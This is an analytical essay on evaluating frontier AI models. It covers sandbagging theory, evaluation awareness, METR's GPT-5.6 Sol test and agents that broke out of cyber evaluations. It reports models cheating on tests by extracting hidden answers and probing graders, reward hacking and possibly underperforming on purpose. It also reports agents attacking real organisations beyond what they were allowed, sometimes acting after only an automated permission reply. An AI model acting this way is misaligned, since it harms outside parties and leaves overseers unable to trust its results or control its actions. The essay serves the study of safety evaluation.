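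(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient was harmed. They warn against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

Fifty failures in a row leave an upper limit of 5.8%, which would mean about 580 successes in 10,000 attempts.

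| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 2,590 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its 32-step network. If all ten had failed, the model's true success rate could still have been one in four. Long tasks are expensive to repeat, so evaluators are likely to have the fewest attempts at the tasks that most resemble a real attack.

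Users will often make far more attempts than the testers did, so even a success rate well below the limit could produce some successes, and an attacker may need only one.

The formula also depends on two assumptions that evaluations often break. The first is that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Fifty attempts at one task can all fail because of the same broken tool, and they are weak evidence about other tasks. The second is that the attempts resemble real use. An attacker who learns from each failure, or who has a better scaffold, may have a success rate well above the formula's upper limit. That limit applies only to the model's success rate in the tester's setup. To claim a limit on the model's capability, the developer has to argue that no realistic setup would do much better.

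Evaluators usually want to rule out several dangers at once, which weakens the conclusion they can draw about each. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops methods for cases in which many outcomes have never occurred and one upper limit must hold for all their probabilities together. If testers try 20 kinds of attack 50 times each and never succeed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of any one kind is 5.8%. A simple correction raises the limit to about 11% if they want 95% confidence that none of the 20 rates exceeds it.

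### What behaviour can show if the model doesn't cooperate

More attempts won't help if the model is failing on purpose. Mahran tries to work out how much an evaluator can learn from a model's behaviour in that case. He groups together all the inputs that the model can't tell apart and assumes that its reply depends only on the input's group. The evaluator also has groups, because a judge, whether a person or another AI model, can miss differences.

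One example is a judge who reads only the final answers of worked solutions. Each solution has an answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, so there are 20 possible solutions, and the judge can't distinguish two with the same answer. One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, and another reads only the answer. The first model can ignore what it knows about the reasoning and reply exactly as the second does, so its replies won't reveal that it knows more.

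A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 can't hide its weakness in the same way. It has to give the same reply to a solution with the answer 8 and an otherwise identical one with the answer 3. If the judge requires the right answer in the reply, the model will fail on one of the two.

Mahran proves that if a model can detect every difference that some weaker model can detect, it can reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and an evaluator who sees only behaviour can't tell which of the two it is. Asking more questions or harder ones doesn't help. Behaviour can show that a model detects a difference, but it can't show that the model doesn't unless the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. Mahran concludes that a safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume this cooperation.

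The result depends on several conditions:

- The model keeps no memory between questions, and the same input always gets the same reply. Mahran handles random sampling by treating the random seed as part of the input.
- The model either detects a difference or doesn't. Real models can be somewhere in between.
- The imitation is exact. An inexact one can differ from the weaker model in ways that an evaluator notices.
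- The model stays the same during the evaluation. Fine-tuning and noise produce a different model, so they can reveal abilities that the result would otherwise allow the model to hide.

The theorem also shows only that a perfect imitation exists, not that the model could work out how to produce one or would try to.

Part of this is true almost by definition, since you can't tell two systems apart by their behaviour if they behave identically. The theory adds a condition under which one system can imitate another this closely, and language models meet it very easily. Mahran counts copying as a way of detecting differences, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word detects every difference between prompts. The practical obstacle is that the model would have to know how a weaker model behaves and reproduce its mistakes consistently, and the theory doesn't cover how hard that is.

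The result means that a developer who relies on failed tests needs some other reason to think that the model was trying. Fine-tuning can supply part of that reason. Mahran also suggests using records that the model can't influence, such as a system log it can't write to, because a false answer may contradict them. The result isn't evidence that current models hide their abilities, or that testers would miss a clumsy attempt.

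### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is one reason to doubt that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, and checked its reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. It refused 34.7% of the time when it made no such remark, 42.6% when it remarked on the user testing its capabilities, and 79.8% when it remarked on the user testing its safety.

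If a capability test used requests like these and counted each refusal as a failure, a model that thought it was being tested for safety would look much less capable than it is. Training the model not to refuse should remove much of this error. This training wouldn't necessarily help if the model complied but did the work badly.

These figures don't show that awareness caused the refusals, because some requests may both look more like a test and give the model more reason to refuse. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave each request equal weight, the order stayed the same, with average refusal rates of 38.8%, 48.7% and 73.6%. The gap between the two kinds of awareness shrank from about 37 to 25 percentage points, while the gap between no remark and awareness of a capability test grew slightly. They had picked the 55 requests because these produced the most awareness, and they tested mainly one model.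 They could count only awareness that the model put into words, so some runs with no remark may have involved awareness too.

A model that knows it is being tested can also score higher, because it may think about how the test works and find a way to pass without doing the task.

### A test at its ceiling

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

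GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

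The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The estimates range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

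Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated may underestimate the model, which might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate, though it seems fairer than the other two options.

These long tasks matter because a time horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds. To find it, evaluators need both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. As models improve, fewer of the existing tasks are too hard, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. METR had some results on hard tasks, but cheating made many of them impossible to interpret.

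METR concluded that none of the three estimates robustly measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also believed that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

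So METR had replaced an inconclusive test with an argument. The argument is plausible, because a sudden jump far beyond other models would probably have shown up on other benchmarks. It is weaker if those benchmarks are near their ceilings or if the model cheated on them too. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR could at least see much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because the model did it fairly openly. METR noted that the model reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, and said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. That model might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection, and METR doesn't think testing before release can determine which.

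## Choosing between an argument, a test and precaution

When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement, it was claiming that a danger was absent. If a claim like that is wrong, a dangerous model goes into use without the safeguards it needs. In August 2026, OpenAI made a claim in the other direction when it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. If Astra had turned out weaker, OpenAI would have spent time and money on safeguards it didn't need.

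Missing a danger usually does far more harm than guarding against one that isn't there. A developer can therefore justify safeguards by showing a modest chance of danger, but it has to show that the chance is very small to justify leaving them out.

### What each choice costs

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two burdens can be. Suppose that a developer doesn't know whether its model has some dangerous capability. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *L* the loss if the developer misses it, *M* the cost of safeguards, *T* the cost of a test, and *s* the chance that the test detects the capability if it is there. The developer has three options, with these expected costs:

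- accept an argument that the capability is absent: *pL*
- add safeguards without waiting for proof: *M*
- test, and add safeguards only if the test finds the capability: *T* + *psM* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

A developer that tests always pays *T*. With probability *ps* the model has the capability and the test finds it, so the developer also pays for safeguards. With probability *p*(1 − *s*) the model has the capability but the test misses it, and the loss follows. The formulas assume that the test never raises a false alarm and that the safeguards always work.

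Suppose *L* = 1000, *M* = 20 and *T* = 2, in millions of dollars, and *s* = 0.8. Testing then costs 2 + 216*p*. Accepting the argument costs 1000*p*, which is less than testing only if *p* is below 2/784, or 0.26%. Safeguards cost 20, which is less than testing only if *p* is above 18/216, or 8.3%.

| Chance that the test detects the capability | Accept the argument | Test | Add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
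| 80% | *p* below 0.26% | 0.26% to 8.3% | above 8.3% |
| 40% | below 0.51% | 0.51% to 3.0% | above 3.0% |
| No test available | below 2% | not possible | above 2% |

With the better test, a developer has to show that the chance of danger is below about one in 390 before skipping both the test and the safeguards, but only has to show that it is above one in 12 before going straight to safeguards.

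Precaution is better than testing when *p* is high because a test that finds nothing leaves too much doubt. If *p* is 10% and the better test finds nothing, the chance that the capability is present falls to 2.2%. That is still above the 2% at which safeguards become worthwhile, so the developer should add them whatever the result.

The less sensitive test is the best choice over a much narrower range. A test with a sensitivity below about 10% would never be the best choice. A poor test also raises the value of *p* at which accepting the argument is the best choice, but only because the alternative is worse, not because the argument is any stronger.

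### The probability is itself argued

The calculation shows how small *p* must be for an argument to replace a test. Its main limitation is that it doesn't provide a way to find *p*. Without a test result, the developer has to argue that *p* is small enough, and the calculation can't show whether that argument succeeds.

Very small probabilities are hard to defend because the argument itself may be wrong. Suppose a developer's argument, if sound, rules out the capability. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound and, if it is, a 30% chance that the model has the capability. Then *p* is 0.3%, which is too high to justify skipping the better test.

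Specialists' predictions can also be far off. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This wasn't quite a fair trial of the prediction, because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The network also had no human defenders. But a developer that had used AISI's prediction as its value of *p* would have left out safeguards that its model needed.

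Whoever estimates *p* may also have a reason to prefer a low figure. The developer pays for the safeguards, while most of the loss would probably fall on other people. If a developer counts only a tenth of *L* as its own loss, it will prefer an argument to the better test until *p* reaches 3.1%, about 12 times the limit when all of *L* is counted. A regulator should therefore set *L* rather than leave it to the developer.

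A developer can also add safeguards first and keep testing while they are in place, although the calculation treats the three options as alternatives. The developer then incurs *M* only until the tests are conclusive. Developers have taken this approach several times since 2025.

### Precautionary ratings

Anthropic's policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy requires ASL-3 for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model had reached that threshold.

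Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company protected Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for these protections, but it had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next top model whether or not it reached the threshold, so that the safeguards would be ready before they were needed and the company could start refining them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it differed in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic added that it takes longer to determine whether a model has reached the threshold as models get closer to it.

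Anthropic says these safeguards involved more than 100 security controls, used some extra computing for the classifiers that screen requests and answers, and occasionally interfered with legitimate questions. Outside testers had also found a small number of jailbreaks that might work, for which Anthropic says it identified fixes. If safeguards sometimes fail, the total burden of precaution is greater than *M*, because part of the possible loss remains.

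OpenAI made similar decisions at its High threshold. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk. In February 2026, it rated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI called both ratings precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that either model met the threshold. It still describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, which refers to the safeguards OpenAI applied and doesn't establish what the model can do.

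In August, OpenAI took precautions with Astra based on preliminary evidence. It introduced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a group of testers.

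If OpenAI had assumed that Astra was below Critical until tests proved otherwise, it would have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks under weaker controls. But one case can't show how often such precautions turn out to be necessary, and Anthropic had not reached a conclusion about Opus 4 when it announced its own precautions.

### Does precaution let developers skip the measurement?

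If developers can add safeguards without proving that a model is dangerous, they may stop trying to find out whether it is. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users see the same safeguards either way, but without a measurement, nobody knows how far past the threshold the model is, whether the safeguards are strong enough for it, or what to compare its successor with.

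Adding safeguards as a precaution at one threshold doesn't settle whether a model has reached the next. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, but its policy still required it to determine that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. That was a claim that a danger was absent, so it carried the heavier burden of proof. OpenAI likewise had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, had reached Critical. A developer that adds safeguards early also has to keep maintaining them, which gives it a reason to find out whether it can remove them. Anthropic said that it would continue its evaluations and might lift the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

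I find this convincing only where a higher threshold exists and someone checks the work on it. At the top threshold, there is nothing further to rule out. Anthropic's announcement set no date for a verdict on Opus 4, and a developer whose safeguards are inexpensive has little reason to hurry. A regulator can meet most of the objection by accepting a precautionary rating only if the developer names the tests it still has to run and says when it will report the results.

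### When the test itself does harm

The running costs of a test can be small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. But *T* should also include any harm that the test may do, and in 2026 several cyber evaluations affected people and organisations outside them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists three cases in which agents got into real systems:

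- In July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by agents that had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations.
- Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its evaluations.
- In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

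After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from two outside testers, one of which was AISI. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge, AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. It stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

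AISI had itself relied, in effect, on an outdated argument that a danger was absent. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, because such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models trained to behave well.

Even a small chance of serious harm from a test can change the choice. If a test has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500, *T* rises by 5, from 2 to 7. The better test is then the best option only when *p* is between 0.89% and 6.0%. For the less sensitive test, the range narrows to between 1.8% and 2.1%. The case for testing is weaker still because the chance of harm isn't fixed. A model that can't break into anything will do little damage in a cyber test, so the test is most dangerous when the model has the capability.

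Evaluators can reduce the harm by isolating the test, but isolation may also make the test less sensitive. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, and both Astra models still succeeded. Isolation therefore did little to weaken that result. If the models had failed, AISI would have had to argue that internet access wouldn't have helped them.

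### Why propensity is harder to argue than capability

Simulation also lets evaluators study unsanctioned attacks without risk to outsiders. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulated cyber evaluations in which it had switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. No real system was involved, so these results are a different kind of evidence from the July incidents, in which agents acted against real targets.

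The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports other results from AISI's simulation, in which internet access appears to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task have failed. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

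Other tests of the same two models point the other way:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's honeypots: attacked a target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's workplace tasks: tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks: serious misbehaviour flagged | 0.135% | 0.063% |
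| Apollo Research's simulated research task: falsified data labels | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

The last four rows alone would support a good argument that Astra was less likely than Sol to attack outsiders, but AISI's result contradicts it. Capabilities are easier to predict than tendencies. A model that can break into a hardened system can usually break into a weaker one, so success on a hard task supports a claim about easier ones. A model's tendency to respect limits in one setting gives much less assurance that it will respect them in another.

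The model's beliefs about its situation also matter more. If a model completes an attack in a faithful simulation, it has the skill, whether or not it knew the target was fake. But if it attacked only because it knew the target was fake, the result is little evidence of what it would do to a real one. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI says its evidence would be notably weaker if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation. It also notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

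The same doubt applies to good behaviour. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

More elicitation brings a capability test closer to the model's true limit. Testers can't measure how often a model would naturally misbehave by applying more pressure, because the pressure changes the situation they want to learn about. OpenAI chose especially difficult tasks for its honeypots, so Sol's 55.4% doesn't estimate how often it would attack something in ordinary use. Low rates can also matter, since two attacks in 500 runs would mean 4,000 in a million under the same conditions.

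A developer who argues that a capable model won't attack anyone is claiming that a danger is absent. All of *L* is at stake, and very little could bring *p* below a fraction of a percent. OpenAI says that Astra's zero on the honeypots doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use, and it monitors the model's actions as a further safeguard. AISI says that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed too, though both could become less reliable as models improve. It based its simulation on attacks that earlier models had attempted, and it considers it an urgent open question how to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

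## Arguing from a model that has already been tested

Many releases are small updates of a model that the developer has already assessed. The developer can run the whole assessment again, or argue that the new model is so close to the old one that the old conclusion still applies. Suppose a full assessment found model A's risks acceptable. If its successor B is no more capable than A, and doesn't differ in any other way that would make it more dangerous, B's risks should be acceptable too. EU law allows a similar inference from one chemical to another.

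This argument claims that a danger is absent, so it carries the heavier burden of proof. It also can't be stronger than the assessment of A. If testers missed one of A's abilities because they didn't try hard enough to elicit it, B probably has it too, and comparing the two models won't reveal it. The verdict on A may also have depended on A's safeguards, in which case B needs safeguards that are at least as effective.

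The closer A was to the danger threshold, the more similar B has to be to A. If A was only just below the threshold, a small improvement could take B over it even though the two models are almost the same.

### The rule in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets conditions for this argument in Appendix 2 to its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. It covers "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and mass manipulation.

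A developer may treat A as a *safe reference model* for one of these risks if three conditions hold:

- A was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, A must have been through the full process of assessment and mitigation, with its risks found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into A's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances. Affordances are the circumstances of use, such as the tools and computing power the model has.
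- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that A's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition has a large exception. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it in full. The argument can then lack its first premise and depend mostly on the third condition, which covers only whether there is some reason for concern.

The code presumes that developers know enough about their own models to meet the second condition. It presumes the same about another company's model if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify on that basis.

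B then counts as *similarly safe or safer* than A for that risk if it meets three more conditions:

- The developer has looked for ways in which B could contribute to the harm and doesn't reasonably foresee a "materially different" scenario from those for A.
- B's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to A's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
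- There is no known difference between the models that the developer could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

So a developer still has to test B to claim this status. It must run the light-weight benchmarks under the code's rules for evaluations and allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about A. The appendix doesn't give a numerical value for that margin.

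The status excuses the developer from bringing in independent external evaluators for the risk in question, but not from running its own evaluations. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on B. If all its models have the status, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

If A stops qualifying as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or to complete every part of the process that it skipped. Six months seems reasonable if the problem is with the evidence about A, but long if A has turned out to be dangerous, because B resembles A and is probably dangerous too. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to restrict B in the meantime, so a regulator would have to rely on other parts of the code.

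### How many questions it takes

Suppose that A answers 62% of a benchmark's questions correctly and B answers 60%. Each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is about what 270 questions give. B's score is lower, so B seems to meet the benchmark condition. But the scores are only estimates of how well the models would do on all questions of that kind. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.24 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on B's advantage is:

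−2 + 1.645 × 4.24 = 5.0 points

So these results are compatible with B being almost five points better than A. If the developer decided beforehand that it could tolerate an advantage of up to 3 points, it hasn't shown that B stays within that limit.

With the same two scores, the number of questions that would show it is:

*n* = 1.645² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.03 + 0.02)² ≈ 515

A developer planning a test should use more than 515 questions. Even if the models' true rates are 62% and 60%, their scores will vary by chance, so a test of that size has only about a 50% chance of showing that B is within the limit. The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance.

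| Largest advantage the developer will tolerate | Questions needed if the scores come out at 62% and 60% | Questions needed for an 80% chance of showing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | about 3,220 | about 7,350 |
| 1 point | about 1,430 | about 3,270 |
| 3 points | about 515 | about 1,180 |
| 5 points | about 265 | about 600 |

These figures assume that B really is two points worse. If B is exactly as good as A, a test needs about 3,240 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that B is within 3 points of A.

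Developers can often use fewer questions, because both models are usually tested on the same ones and tend to get the same ones wrong. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3 points and the upper limit on B's advantage falls to 2.9. The original 270 questions are then just enough. For this comparison, the developer needs A's result on each question as well as its overall score.

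A result "within the margin of error" can hide a large difference if the test is small. With only 30 questions, B could score ten points above A without the difference being statistically significant. A developer that treated every insignificant difference as a tie could pass more easily by using a worse test. The code guards against this by requiring the margin of error to be negligible, and it lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

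The code also requires *all* of B's scores to be at or below A's. If B is exactly as good as A and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks, the chance that B scores at or below A on every one is about one in a thousand, ignoring ties. So in practice, a developer will usually have to argue that some higher scores are noise or don't matter. A reviewer should ask whether, before seeing the results, the developer set a limit on how much higher B could score, and why a difference of that size wouldn't change the risk.

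### What developers have done

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an update of Claude Opus 4. It had published a system card for Opus 4 in May, which is a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains why it didn't have to repeat the whole assessment. Its policy at the time required one only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two changes would have met that standard:

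- a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the risky fields (effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms)
- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so its policy required no further testing for dangerous capabilities. It ran automated tests anyway, to track how capabilities were developing and to check its assumptions. *Opus 4.1 is an incremental improvement*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the extra tests but accepts that there has to be some threshold for requiring them, since nobody wants a full round for every tiny update.

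Anthropic also ran a shorter version of its other safety tests. It tested single replies to harmful requests in English only, and Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly 98.76% of the time, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. An AI auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, many in extreme scenarios, to look for large changes in behaviour. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

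Anthropic reused Opus 4's threat models, most of its test methods and its ASL-3 protections for the new model. Because it was unclear whether Opus 4 needed those protections, it was also unclear whether the new model did.

The first similarity argument contained a second one. Anthropic tested for blackmail in a simulated scenario and found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. But it ran this test on versions still in training, which it describes as extremely similar to the released models but not identical, so applying the result to the released models relies on that similarity. Using these versions is probably harmless for a rough comparison, but it would matter more if a decision to release the model depended on the result.

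The published results for A can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) corrected the Opus 4 system card because it gave incorrect figures for a test with impossible coding tasks. The correct figures had first appeared in the Opus 4.1 addendum. A developer that compares B's new results with A's published ones may be relying on incorrect figures for A, so it is safer to run both models again side by side.

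OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Critics objected because it did better than some of OpenAI's existing models, especially at programming. Calling a model "not frontier" compares it with the most advanced models in general, but a similarity argument has to name the reference model and give the results for both models so that others can check the comparison.

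In the 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the reference was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, instead of the direct predecessor. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons and to automated AI research, and for the risk of serious misalignment. It concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remained low with its current safeguards.

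A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, reports that Anthropic relied on this comparison when it decided not to write a new Risk Report, the broader analysis that its current policy calls for. Anthropic did run evaluations, so the critique is wrong where it describes this as a decision not to test. Its stronger objection is that the comparison may not support the conclusion. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological threats, but Anthropic discounted both results. One tested whether the model could evade the screening of orders for synthetic DNA or similar material, and the other tested how well it could predict properties of RNA.

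Under the EU code, Anthropic would have to show that these gains were minor and didn't materially increase the risk. It would also have to consider two routes to harm that, according to the critique, it added to its analysis after Mythos Preview: undermining research at other AI companies and undermining the decisions of major governments. Mythos Preview may pose these dangers too, but the earlier assessment didn't cover them, so that assessment can't show whether Opus 4.8 does.

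The critique also points out that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for the more serious chemical and biological risks. The old wording concerned help for people trying to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons, while the new wording concerns replacing the expertise of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the critique considers it a higher bar. If the critique is right, a model that falls below the new threshold could still be above the old one. A developer that carries over a verdict from an earlier model should check that the threshold still means the same thing.

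How much a new model appears to add depends on which model it is compared with. According to the critique, Opus 4.8 produced a fully working attack on 8.8% of targets in a Firefox browser test with safeguards off, about seven times the 1.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Compared with Mythos Preview, which is much stronger at cyberattacks, Opus 4.8 adds nothing new. The comparison with Mythos Preview is the right one for the frontier of capability, but it is enough for a release decision only if the two models will be available to similar people under similar safeguards. The code lists the release strategy and the number of users among the sources of risk.

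Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5.5 later in 2026. It said the model was no more capable than the company's most advanced models, and less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of the company's tests. "Most" is weaker than the EU code's "all", so a reviewer applying the code would want to know which tests were exceptions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

B may score the same as A on a benchmark and still do more harm in use if it has more tools or computing power than it had in the test. For the purposes of comparison, the code treats each version of a model as a separate model, even if the versions differ only in their tools or safeguards. If a developer benchmarks A and B without a web browser and then releases B with one, it has compared the wrong version of B. The same is true if B can spend more computing time on its answers in use than it could in the test.

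B can also be more dangerous because it is cheaper or faster. Suppose both models succeed at an attack in 1% of independent attempts, but B costs a tenth as much to run. An attacker whose budget pays for ten attempts with A has a 9.6% chance of at least one success. The same budget pays for 100 attempts with B, which raises the chance to 63%. A benchmark that scores one attempt per question would show no difference between the models. The code includes rapid and parallel operation among the affordances that can create risk, so a developer who relies on similarity should compare costs as well as scores.

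A new round of post-training, in which developers refine a model's behaviour after its main training, can change the model's tendencies and its resistance to attack without much change in its capability scores. The critique of the Opus 4.8 card reports a test of attacks on models while they operate a computer. With safeguards on, an attacker who could try 200 times succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7 and 21.4% for Mythos Preview. Nobody could have inferred this from Opus 4.8 being less capable than Mythos Preview. If the verdict on the tested model depended on how well it resisted attack, the developer has to test the new model's resistance directly.

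Post-training that has only taught B to refuse more requests can also make B look weaker than it is. Unequal elicitation can have the same effect, for example if testers spent weeks on A and a day on B. In a fair comparison, testers use versions of both models with as few safeguards as possible and adapt the prompts and tools to each model.

A new model can have the same average result as its predecessor and still do worse on some tests. Opus 4.1 reward hacked (satisfied the letter of a task through a loophole) at the same average rate as Opus 4 across Anthropic's tests, but it did slightly worse on some of them. Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely to reward hack in real use.

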